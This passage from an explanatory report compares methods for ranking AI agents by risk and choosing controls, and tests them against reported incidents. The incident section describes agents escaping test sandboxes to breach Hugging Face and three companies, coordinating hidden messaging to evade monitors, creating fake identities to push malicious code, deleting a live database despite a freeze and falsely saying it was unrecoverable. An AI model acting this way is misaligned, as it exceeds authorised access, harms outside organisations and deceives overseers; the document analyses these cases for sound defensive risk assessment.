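| Invoice payer | It makes payments nobody authorised | 3 | 3 | Yes | No (9) |
| Test coder | It attacks an outside system | 5 | 2 | No | Yes (10) |

The rule with two minimums drops the test coder's most serious risk because it seems unlikely, and the product rule drops the invoice payer's most serious risk. Both rules would drop a catastrophe with a likelihood of 1. The company could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, regardless of likelihood.

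The CV screener has the second-highest product but the lowest CBRA score and TrustX average of the four. The company would have to add the risk of an unfair shortlist itself, because the published register lists biased decisions among its harms but has no entry for unfair shortlists.

### Estimating a loss

For some agents, the company can estimate the possible loss directly:

Possible loss = value per action × actions per hour × hours until detection

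Suppose the invoice payer can make 40 payments an hour of up to €500 each, and the accounts department would take six hours to notice a fault. The possible loss is €500 × 40 × 6 = €120,000. This is a worst case, in which every payment is wrong and at the limit, and no supplier returns the money. A daily cap of €10,000 would reduce the possible loss to €10,000 if someone noticed the fault the same day.

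The estimate suggests that the invoice payer's CBRA impact rating of 1 may be too low. If the company considers €120,000 a moderate loss, the rating should be 2. That raises the score from 18 to 36 and moves the invoice payer above the marketing assistant and the test coder.

A similar calculation can use test results to estimate ordinary mistakes. As the previous section showed, 20 clean test runs are still consistent with up to about 140 wrong payments in every 1,000, which could be worth up to €70,000. After 299 clean runs, the upper limit would be about ten in every 1,000, worth up to €5,000. The company could see from these figures that more testing could rule out a large loss, which it could not see from a rating of 1 to 3.

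The method works less well for the other agents. If the marketing assistant could read 2,000 customer records an hour, it could expose 12,000 in six hours, but the cost of each exposed record would depend on what it contained and who obtained it. The test coder might do great damage with one break-in, so multiplying by the number of actions makes little sense. An unfair shortlist would mostly harm applicants, and a figure for the company's own losses would leave out that harm.

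### Problems with multiplying ratings

The loss formula multiplies real quantities, such as hours, where six is twice as much as three. CBRA multiplies ordinal ratings, which show order but not how far apart things are, so an autonomy rating of 2 does not mean twice as much autonomy as a 1.

This can make a ranking depend on arbitrary numbering. An agent rated 2 on every factor scores 16 under CBRA, slightly below the invoice payer's 18. If the Cloud Security Alliance had numbered the same three levels 1, 3 and 4, the first agent would score 81 and the invoice payer 48, reversing their order.

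The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a well-known criticism of such scoring in 2008, in his work on risk matrices, the grids that combine a likelihood rating with an impact rating. A presentation from INCOSE (2022), the systems engineering society, raises similar objections to how analysts rate risks to weapon systems. It says that arithmetic on ordinal ratings is invalid, that people score inconsistently even with strict categories, and that a matrix cannot clearly rank many pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks get the same rating.

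The steps on an ordinary risk scale can be uneven, and multiplying the ratings hides the differences. In Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, the lowest likelihood rating covers chances below 1%, and the next covers chances below 30%. An impact rating of 4 starts at $1 million and a 5 at $3.5 million, so losses of $4 million and $400 million both get a 5.

CBRA also counts permissions and autonomy twice. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the harm that is plausible given the agent's permissions and autonomy, then multiplies it by both. The test coder's internet connection raises its permission from 2 to 3 and its impact from 1 to 3, so the connection alone multiplies its score by 4.5.

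The totals are also easy to misread. Four ratings from 1 to 3 make 81 combinations but only 15 different totals. The median across those combinations is 12, which can look low because the scale runs to 81.

Still, unlike addition, multiplication reflects that a lack of human approval is more dangerous when the agent has broad permissions. Averaging can hide a severe impact. GenSecAI's *Risk scoring* averages four kinds of impact before adjusting for scope, so an agent that scores 10 out of 10 for loss of confidentiality and 1 for each of the others averages only 3.25. Using the maximum score avoids that problem but creates ties, and, as the Delegation Risk Framework points out, it ignores the cumulative effect of many medium risks.

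A CBRA total is therefore best used for a rough first sort. The difference between 27 and 6 is probably meaningful, but the difference between 18 and 16 is not. When two agents have close scores, the assessor should try changing each doubtful rating by one. The invoice payer could score from 12 to 36, depending on whether its spending limit lowers its autonomy to 2 and whether the possible loss raises its impact to 2. A score of 18 is not enough reason to rank it firmly below the marketing assistant.

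### Autonomy and write access

Some scales rank agents solely by how independently they act. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang (2025) criticises one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose four levels run from read-only systems that a person starts to fully autonomous systems that start themselves. Huang argues that this confuses how independently an agent acts with whether it can change anything. An agent that searches millions of records all day without supervision could leak a lot of data even if it can't alter any. Another that alters records only after a person approves each change could still corrupt them if the approver missed an error.

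The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* has a similar weakness. It rates an agent that follows a fixed rule and has no memory as low risk because its behaviour is highly predictable. But an agent with the rule "pay every invoice" would be perfectly predictable and could still empty a bank account.

Huang proposes a grid with two axes, access and autonomy. Read-only access counts as 1, write-only as 2, and both together as 3. Autonomy also runs from 1 to 3, and the risk score is the product of the two. The grid is clearer than the single line, but multiplying the values can contradict Huang's own ranking of risks. Huang considers a read-only fraud detector that runs without supervision inherently less risky than an agent that can write only with human approval. Yet the fraud detector scores 1 × 3 = 3 and the writing agent scores 2 × 1 = 2, which puts the fraud detector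 in a band that calls for closer monitoring.

The grid also leaves out what the agent can read or change. The marketing assistant, the invoice payer and the test coder can all read and write without approval, so each would score 9. The company would learn more by recording the two ratings separately and naming the systems they apply to.

### Where test results fit

None of the three published frameworks uses a measured capability score as a direct input. CBRA's four factors describe an agent's role, freedom, permissions and possible damage, but not its skill. The TrustX framework has a checklist of 20 capabilities for coding assistants, such as detecting bugs and generating tests, but it records only whether an assistant has each function, not how well the function works. Liu and colleagues also leave the checklist out of the final calculation.

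The Singapore framework comes closest. Its register includes the risk that a model is too weak or unreliable. Khoo and colleagues rate this risk 4 for both impact and likelihood in the Researcher example, explaining that weaker models make more errors and are more prone to prompt injection. An assessor could base this rating on tests, but a stronger model would only lower it. The register has no entry for a model that is dangerous because it is highly skilled.

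The test coder's CBRA score would therefore stay at 27 if the company switched it from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra did far better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. To reflect the change, the company has to add those test results itself.

One way is to use them to set likelihood ratings. The test coder's rating of 2 for attacking an outside system was a guess. If the agent ran on Sol, which went beyond its authorised target in about half of OpenAI's scope tests, a 4 would be easier to defend. OpenAI designed those tests to provoke the behaviour, so the true rate in ordinary work is probably lower. A 4 would raise the product from 10 to 20, level with the marketing assistant, and the risk would pass both of the Singapore rules.

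*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, which evaluates AI models, describes another method, which doesn't use multiplication. For each threat, it lists combinations of minimum capability levels that would be enough to carry out the threat. A system poses the threat if it meets every minimum in at least one combination. The company could add access to these lists. An agent would then pose a serious hacking risk if its model could break into a weakly defended server and its network connection could reach one. The test coder might meet both conditions. The CV screener wouldn't meet the network condition, even if it ran on the same model.

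The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate rating system, RiskRubric, that does use measured attack success rates. It combines the results of structured attacks on AI models with ratings for impact and likelihood. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced plans to extend the system to agents and to the servers that connect them to tools. Such a rating could add evidence that CBRA lacks, although a general test of an agent product would not include the company's own credentials and data.

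If the company has time to examine two agents, it should choose the marketing assistant and the test coder. They have the highest CBRA scores and TrustX averages, and the Singapore ratings lead to the same choice once the test coder's likelihood reflects the tests. The invoice payer is close enough behind them that a cap on its daily payments would be worth adding straight away.

### Whether good monitoring should lower a rank

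CBRA's score includes credit for controls. The Cloud Security Alliance tells assessors to lower the autonomy rating for enforced safeguards, including approval steps, rollback and complete logs. One of its reasons for lowering the permission rating is that all events are exported to the customer's security monitoring system. An assessor might therefore reduce the marketing assistant's permission rating from 3 to 2 because its logs are excellent, which would cut its score from 27 to 18 even though it could still send every customer record to a stranger.

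A risk score can reflect controls that the team is supposed to consider later. Under the Singapore framework, a team rates risks, chooses controls, and then considers what risk remains. But in the Researcher example, Khoo and colleagues rate one kind of prompt injection as very unlikely because the system already uses delimiters, markers that separate untrusted text from instructions, and this rating puts the risk below the threshold. The framework recommends delimiters as a control for this risk and marks them as a fundamental requirement, so a team would probably keep them. If an optional control lowered a rating in the same way, the circular reasoning described in the first section could lead a team to remove it.

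A limit that another system enforces, such as a read-only credential or a spending cap in the payment software, holds even if the model misbehaves. Because it changes what the agent can do, it can reasonably lower the first score, provided someone has tested it. Monitoring doesn't change what the agent can do, and it helps only if someone responds in time.

Monitoring helps more when harm builds up slowly. If an accountant checked the invoice payer every hour instead of every six, the possible loss would fall from €120,000 to €20,000. An hourly check would do little to limit the harm from the marketing assistant, because one email can send out a large file of customer records in seconds. It might also come too late to stop the test coder from breaking into a server.

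Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* shows what happens when one number has to cover both danger and defence. Its formula combines attack surface (*A*), blast radius (*B*) and defence controls (*D*):

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

If *A* is 5 and *B* is 8, the score is 4 with no defences and 8 when *D* reaches 7, where the attack surface cancels out and the score equals the blast radius. A higher score is meant to be better because it represents how much capability an organisation can adopt with matching defences. The score may help a buyer compare products, but a company that ranked its agents by it could place a well-defended agent with an enormous blast radius next to a harmless one, or mistake a high score for high risk.

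The company should instead record two scores for each agent, one without monitoring and human checks and one with them. For the invoice payer, these would be €120,000 and €20,000. If the accountant who makes the hourly check goes on holiday and nobody takes over, the €120,000 figure applies again.

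## How well the rankings fit known incidents

The company chose the marketing assistant and the test coder based only on ratings. One way to check that choice is to apply the same methods to agents that later did damage, using only what their owners could have known beforehand. In several of the best-documented cases, which date from 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations.

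### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a research model never meant for release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The declared context was an internal test in a closed environment. Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list that use, and the Act excludes most testing before release, so ranking these agents by purpose would have put them at the bottom of the list or left them off it.

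Their access was harder to judge. The agents could not contact the internet directly, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store that could fetch files from outside. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's live dataset service, taken production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

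OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and 12 days after the agents first got online. The estimate of how much the invoice payer could lose assumed that someone would notice a fault within six hours.

An assessor who tried to load an outside web page from the test environment would probably have failed and recorded no internet access. A more careful assessor would have listed Artifactory as a process that had its own internet connection and took instructions from the agents. Whether the agents could get out through it depended on how good the model was at finding flaws, which was what ExploitGym was measuring. An access map that ignored the model's abilities would therefore have understated what the agents could reach, because a capable enough model can exploit a service it is allowed to use to get access it was never given.

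OpenAI did not have to predict that agents could reach the internet, because agents in training runs had already done so through Artifactory by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of the activity at about that time. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to probe the network, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took Artifactory offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. A ranking updated after any of these events would have recorded that agents had already obtained internet access.

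The agents also worked together, which OpenAI had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents took part in experiments even though they risked failing their own tasks by doing so, and the group reached milestones that METR says no agent could have reached alone.

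Khoo and colleagues list delegation to other agents as a capability, defined as assigning subtasks and coordinating the work. An assessor who filled in that list from OpenAI's design would have left delegation out, since each agent was supposed to be alone. The TrustX rule that a group takes the tier of its riskiest member would not have helped much either, because the agents were near copies of one another and the extra danger came from their numbers.

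### Three companies breached from a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Across six of these runs, Claude broke into the live systems of three real organisations.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

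| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package it had published, and further infrastructure at a security company | Suspected it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea |
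| A research model (one run) | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

This is almost exactly the test coder's situation. Somebody had written "no internet access" but nobody had tested the claim by trying to load an outside page. That check takes a minute and would have caught all three cases, so they are the clearest support for ranking agents by tested access.

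Skill mattered less here than at Hugging Face. Claude got into these systems with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so a test of advanced hacking would have added little to the ranking. An older or weaker model on the same open connection might have done similar damage.

Two of the checks in the access section could have missed the danger even with the connection correctly recorded. The lethal trifecta requires access to private data, and these agents had none until they stole it. Meta's Rule of Two could also have missed the danger if the assessor counted only the owner's systems as sensitive. Anthropic similarly concludes that a capable agent can be a serious threat even in an environment that holds nothing sensitive.

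The Mythos 5 run also shows how an inventory can be wrong about money. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get funds for a number and failed, then found an email provider that did not ask for one. An assessor would have written "none" under payments. That would have correctly described the tools the agent was given, but not what it could try to get over an open connection.

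Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' aims match what people want. The company has an interest in that interpretation, though it also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. Agents can be ranked without settling which kind of failure this was, because the connection was open either way.

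### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during ordinary use. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones.

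Annex III does not list writing software as a use, so only the agent's permissions would have attracted attention. It could delete live records, and the sole safeguard was an instruction in a chat. Almost any agent with that permission could have done the same damage, however weak its model, because deleting a database takes one command.

An assessor who counted the freeze as a limit on the agent's access would have made the same mistake as one who trusted the label "isolated", because the freeze was an instruction that the model could ignore. A read-only credential would have blocked changes even if the model ignored the instruction.

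### The same access with different models

In all three cases so far, the owner was wrong about what the agent could reach or change. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately let its agents use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

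In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, although it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant.

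The raw counts of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol need adjusting because the models had different numbers of runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The share of runs in which the model went out of scope was about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for Sol. If the two models were equally likely to do so and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time.

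The runs were not independent, though. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also found that it had misconfigured some runs, so that the task wrongly appeared to require going beyond the intended scope. If more of those runs used Mythos 5, some of the gap would come from the prompts. AISI gives no breakdown by prompt or by network, so a difference between the models is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

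The zero for the other five models is even weaker evidence. If their 44 runs were divided evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

Even with these doubts, the results count against ranking by access alone. CBRA would give all seven models the same score because they had the same connection, freedom and possible targets. The score would show how bad a run could get, but not which model was more likely to reach that outcome.

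Published tests of the models would not have resolved this either. Sol went beyond its authorised target about half the time in OpenAI's scope tests, but once in 35 runs in AISI's. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI had chosen very difficult or impossible tasks, but a company that used either one in its own ranking could get the ranking badly wrong.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. An accurate access map was not enough, because nobody had rescored it for the new models.

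### What each method would have said

The table compares the cases using one reasonable set of CBRA ratings. The first three rows use the test coder's ratings, before and after someone discovers its internet connection. For Replit, the lower score is what the agent would get if the freeze had removed its ability to change live data.

| Case | Ranking by purpose | CBRA score from the owner's beliefs | CBRA score from actual access | What a score of access leaves out |
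|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No listed use | 6 | 27 | The model could open a route for itself, and agents could combine |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No listed use | 6 | 27 | Whether the model stops when it realises the target is real |
| AISI's runs | No listed use | 27 | 27 | Which model was more likely to go out of scope |
| Replit | No listed use | 12 | 54 | Whether the model obeys an instruction to stop |

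Looking up an agent's purpose in Annex III fails in every row. CBRA does well when the assessor knows what the agent can actually access and badly when the assessor relies on the owner's description, so most of the benefit comes from checking access and little from the formula.

The TrustX framework would have put all of these agents in its high tier, with or without the mistaken beliefs, because they acted without real-time oversight. That is a success, but weak evidence for the framework, because the same rule put all four of the example company's agents in that tier and would have done the same with every agent in OpenAI's tests that never attacked anyone.

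No such ranking can prevent every incident. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, a coding agent, into spying on about 30 targets, with the agent carrying out 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers were running the agent themselves, so they had no reason to rank it. Only the developer or the targets' defences could have stopped them.

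### Why incidents are a biased test

These cases make ranking by access look better than ranking by purpose, partly because of how they came to light. Most are break-ins during cybersecurity tests, run by organisations that keep full transcripts and have chosen to publish. An unfair hiring tool might go unnoticed, even by the applicants, and never lead to a technical report. If the collection included such cases, the EU's list of sensitive uses would look much better. The company should still treat the CV screener as a concern, even though nothing like it appears in the table.

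Even among break-ins, many probably go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, which found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. According to the researchers, OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. This went on for about two months, and incident counts made during that time would have missed it.

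METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Until companies do this, the total will mostly depend on who has looked for incidents and who has published what they found.

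The agents that caused no harm are just as important. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined the attack. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. That rate cannot be compared with AISI's one in 12, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins among runs where access was merely possible, while AISI counted attempts on a connection it had opened itself. In all three cases, though, most agents with broad access did nothing wrong. A high rank is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular run will end badly, but it indicates how much damage is possible if one does.

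The harmless runs also suggest that impossible tasks can lead agents to cheat or go out of scope, a cause that none of the scoring methods includes. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. AISI suspects the same cause in its misconfigured runs, although some of its agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed. An organisation could therefore raise the risk by assigning an impossible task, even if the model and its access stayed the same.

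Hindsight may also have influenced the scores in the table above, because the person who assigned them knew how the incidents ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI agrees that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But the staff who let the June run continue did not know what would follow, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the message board. A fairer test would give assessors the records up to 7 July, mixed with records of tests that ended harmlessly, and ask them to rank both without knowing which was which.

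The evidence about the breach itself also has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command, though only on a small scale. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the account of what the agents took from Hugging Face comes mainly from OpenAI, although Hugging Face confirmed that some of the stolen credentials matched.

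### A vendor's ranking of 100 agents

The security company Adversa AI has ranked a much larger group, 100 popular agents, with its AIRQ method in *The AI risk quadrant for agents*. Adversa sells AI security, so it gains when agents look unsafe, but it publishes its method and invites others to use it.

Adversa scores each claimed defence separately from the evidence for it, giving more weight to source code or an outside assessment than to a sales document. Its most useful finding is that 83% of the defences claimed for these agents cannot be publicly verified. The defences may still exist, since a supplier may have good reasons to keep the details private. But a buyer who lowers an agent's rank because of such a claim is trusting the supplier's description, much as Anthropic trusted the statement that its test environments were offline.

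Other results are less informative than they sound. Adversa finds the lethal trifecta in 98% of the agents, so on this evidence the trifecta hardly distinguishes commercial products, and a company has to look at how it has configured each one. Adversa also reports that whether an agent executes tools, and whether it does so in a sandbox, explains 76% of blast radius. That figure may largely reflect how Adversa built its scale, because Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* lists code execution, network reach and file access among the components of the blast radius score. It does not measure damage in real incidents.

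Adversa AI also warns against comparing agents of different classes, such as a coding agent and a voice agent, because the comparison can be a category error. This is sensible advice for a buyer choosing between similar products, but it makes the ranking much less useful to the example company, which needs to compare a coding agent with one that pays invoices.

### Agreement between assessors and prediction

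Two basic tests of a ranking method are whether different assessors give the same agent similar ratings and whether agents in higher tiers go on to cause more or worse incidents.

The TrustX paper reports no test of whether two people would assign the same tiers or whether the tiers predict later outcomes. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agent configurations, not specific systems with a history. These examples show only that the method can produce different tiers.

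Testing agreement is cheap. Two people rate the same agents separately, and the company compares the results. The raw percentage of matches can mislead, however, when most agents land in one tier. Suppose two assessors each put 90% of agents in the high tier at random, without reading the files. They would still agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

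κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two assessors who agreed on 85% of agents would have a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A method that rates nearly everything high is therefore especially likely to look reliable when judged by percentage agreement. The company would learn more by comparing individual ratings, for example by checking whether both assessors recorded the test coder's internet connection.

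Prediction is much harder to test, because serious incidents are rare. If the company's agents made 1,000 runs a month in total and caused one break-in every 23,500 runs, as in Anthropic's review, the company would wait nearly two years on average for the first break-in. By then it would probably have replaced every model. Several companies could pool their records, as long as each finalized its rankings before the incidents and also reported the agents that did nothing wrong. This is one argument for the tracking that METR wants.

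In the meantime, the company can count smaller, more frequent events, such as blocked connections, attempts to use a decoy credential and refused payments. If the test coder produced no more of these than the CV screener over several months, the company would have some reason to doubt its estimate of how likely the test coder is to go wrong. It would have learned little about how much damage the test coder could do, because the connection would still be open.

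## Choosing controls and oversight from the rank

The example company has decided which two agents to examine first, but neither is safer yet. The marketing assistant can still email customer records to a stranger, and the test coder still has an internet connection. For each agent, somebody now has to remove the access its task doesn't need, limit the access that remains, choose which actions a person must approve, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

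Taking the steps in that order saves work. If an agent can't delete records, nobody has to approve its deletions or watch for them. Sometimes the company can take the agent out of part of the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. For example, an ordinary program could pay every invoice that matches its order exactly and leave the rest to the invoice-paying agent.

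### What each tier requires

The Singapore framework attaches controls to individual risks, and Khoo and colleagues grade the controls instead of the agents. In their Researcher example, the ten remaining risks lead to 17 controls. For prompt injection through malicious websites, they suggest filtering inputs for attacks, cleaning web text before it enters the prompt, and using a search service that returns structured results.

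In the TrustX framework, Liu and colleagues assign each agent to one tier, which comes with a set of controls. In May 2026, Gartner published a four-level scheme based mainly on how independently an agent acts. IT-Online (2026), a South African news site, describes the levels.

| Scheme | Level | Where it applies | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework | 0, cardinal | Fundamental requirements | Teams must adopt them |
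| Singapore framework | 1, standard | Other relevant risks | Teams should adopt or adapt them |
| Singapore framework | 2, best practice | High-risk systems | Recommended |
| TrustX | Low | Low-risk agents | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| TrustX | Medium | Medium-risk agents | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| TrustX | High | High-risk agents | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and possibly board approval |
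| Gartner | 1, observe | The agent only reads, and only the person asking sees the output | Narrow data access, user authentication, usage logs, basic tests |
| Gartner | 2, advise | The agent drafts or recommends, and a person acts | Level 1 controls, accuracy tests, training on how far to rely on the agent |
| Gartner | 3, act with approval | A person approves every action | Security tests, approval records, a plan for incidents |
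| Gartner | 4, act autonomously | People review exceptions and logs | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, automatic shutdown |

The CV screener would be at Gartner's Level 2 and the other three agents at Level 4, while all four are in the TrustX high tier. The company can't tell from either result which controls to buy first. Gartner warns that failures are most likely when organisations confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access, but its levels mostly describe the ability to act, so an agent that summarises public reports and one that summarises medical records could both be at Level 1.

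The packages are more useful as a minimum. Every agent should have a named owner, its own credential, logs it cannot change and a tested way to stop it, whatever its tier. These controls take few resources, and they still help if the rank is wrong. The test coder would have ranked last if the company had believed its label, and a low-tier agent might not have a kill switch under the TrustX packages.

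### Why two agents in one tier need different controls

The marketing assistant and the test coder have the same CBRA score, TrustX tier and Gartner level, but they need different controls. The assistant needs limits on whom it can email and which records it can read; a closed network would stop it from doing its job. The test coder needs a closed network, because a list of approved recipients would not stop it from attacking a server.

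Liu and colleagues allow for such differences with a checklist that changes the recommended controls but not the tier. The checklist covers, for instance, whether the agent handles personal data, processes financial transactions, makes lending decisions or coordinates with other agents.

An agent may also need different controls for different actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. The row records how independently the AI may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what should prompt a review of the decision. Zeltser wrote the guide for security teams but says the same columns would suit an agent that screens CVs or pays invoices.

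For the invoice payer, the company might set autonomy like this:

| Action | Autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Acts alone | A mistake costs little until a payment follows |
| Pay an approved supplier up to €500 | Acts alone, within caps on the total | The possible loss is limited and the supplier is known |
| Pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed | Needs approval | The money may go to a fraudster |
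| Renew a subscription or accept terms | Not allowed | It would commit the company to a contract |

Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from mailboxes. He considers it safe for the agent to read every mailbox, but a wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. The stricter rule should therefore apply to deletion. However, reading is safe only if the agent cannot send out what it reads.

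### Removing access and capping the rest

The marketing assistant needs names, email addresses and perhaps the category of each customer's last purchase. The company can give it a copy of the database with only those fields, so a successful attack could not reveal bank details or complaints. A limit of 200 records an hour, set in the database, would reduce the number of records the assistant could expose in six hours from 12,000 to 1,200.

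These limits belong in systems that the model cannot change and that check every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds an outside scheduling tool, gives it broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can use sensitive account functions because the agent relies on the saved approval. The attacker also moves to neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds. Checking each request would have kept the attacker out of the account functions, and stronger barriers between the agents could have protected the refunds.

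The invoice payer's limit of €500 applies only to single payments, so the company should add caps on totals:

- **All suppliers:** a daily cap of €10,000 limits the loss from a fault that nobody notices for several hours.
- **Each supplier:** a daily cap of €500 without approval stops the agent from paying a €900 bill in two halves on the same day.
- **Longer periods:** a weekly cap for each supplier catches a bill that the agent splits across several days.

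Past payments can show where to set each cap. If the busiest ordinary day came to €9,000, a cap of €10,000 would rarely interrupt normal work. A cap of €5,000 might stop the agent every few days, and staff would soon get used to raising it without checking the payments.

The marketing assistant's company card needs similar treatment. The company could replace it with one that works only at chosen advertising platforms and has a monthly budget. An attacker could still waste that budget on ads, but couldn't use the card to buy anything else.

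### Which actions a person should approve

Approval works best for rare actions that are damaging or hard to reverse, such as paying into a new bank account or sending customer data to a new address. The joint guidance recommends agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model, because text that misleads one may mislead the others. But OpenAI's automatic reviewer substantially reduced failures in the company's own tests, so a second check by software can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails.

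Human approval suits the test coder poorly. The agent may run hundreds of commands in an hour, and a reviewer could rarely tell from one command whether it was debugging a program or exploring the network. Closing the network connection is more reliable than asking someone to judge each command.

When a payment needs approval, the reviewer has to see the original invoice, the matching order, recent payments to the same supplier, and whether the bank account matches the one on file, not just the supplier's name and the amount. The software should fetch this information from the original systems. If it shows only the agent's summary, an agent that has acted on a false invoice may repeat its false information to the reviewer.

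The reviewer also needs to know the reason for the request. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the rule that triggered the request and the quantity the software measured. A message such as "This would be the fourth payment to this supplier today, and the usual maximum is one" gives the reviewer something to investigate.

An approval should cover only the exact action shown on the screen. If the agent later changes the amount or the account, the payment system should require a new approval.

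### Approval fatigue

Gartner warns that reviewers can approve actions less carefully when they are rushed or tired, which can create a false sense of safety. The risk is greatest at its third level, because a person has to approve every action. Anthropic has also observed that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Both warnings are plausible, but neither organization shows how many requests a person can handle before they stop reading them properly. Gartner gives no measurements, so a company should measure the effect on its own reviewers.

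Approving everything is a poor use of a reviewer's attention. Suppose the invoice payer handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets two wrong. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 33 hours a month and would see 499 correct invoices for every wrong one. Now suppose software flags 50 invoices with warning signs, such as a repeated invoice number, and both wrong ones are among them. The reviewer would see 24 correct invoices for every wrong one, and could spend five minutes on each in just over four hours.

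This works only if the warning signs are good, so someone should also check a random sample of the other 950.

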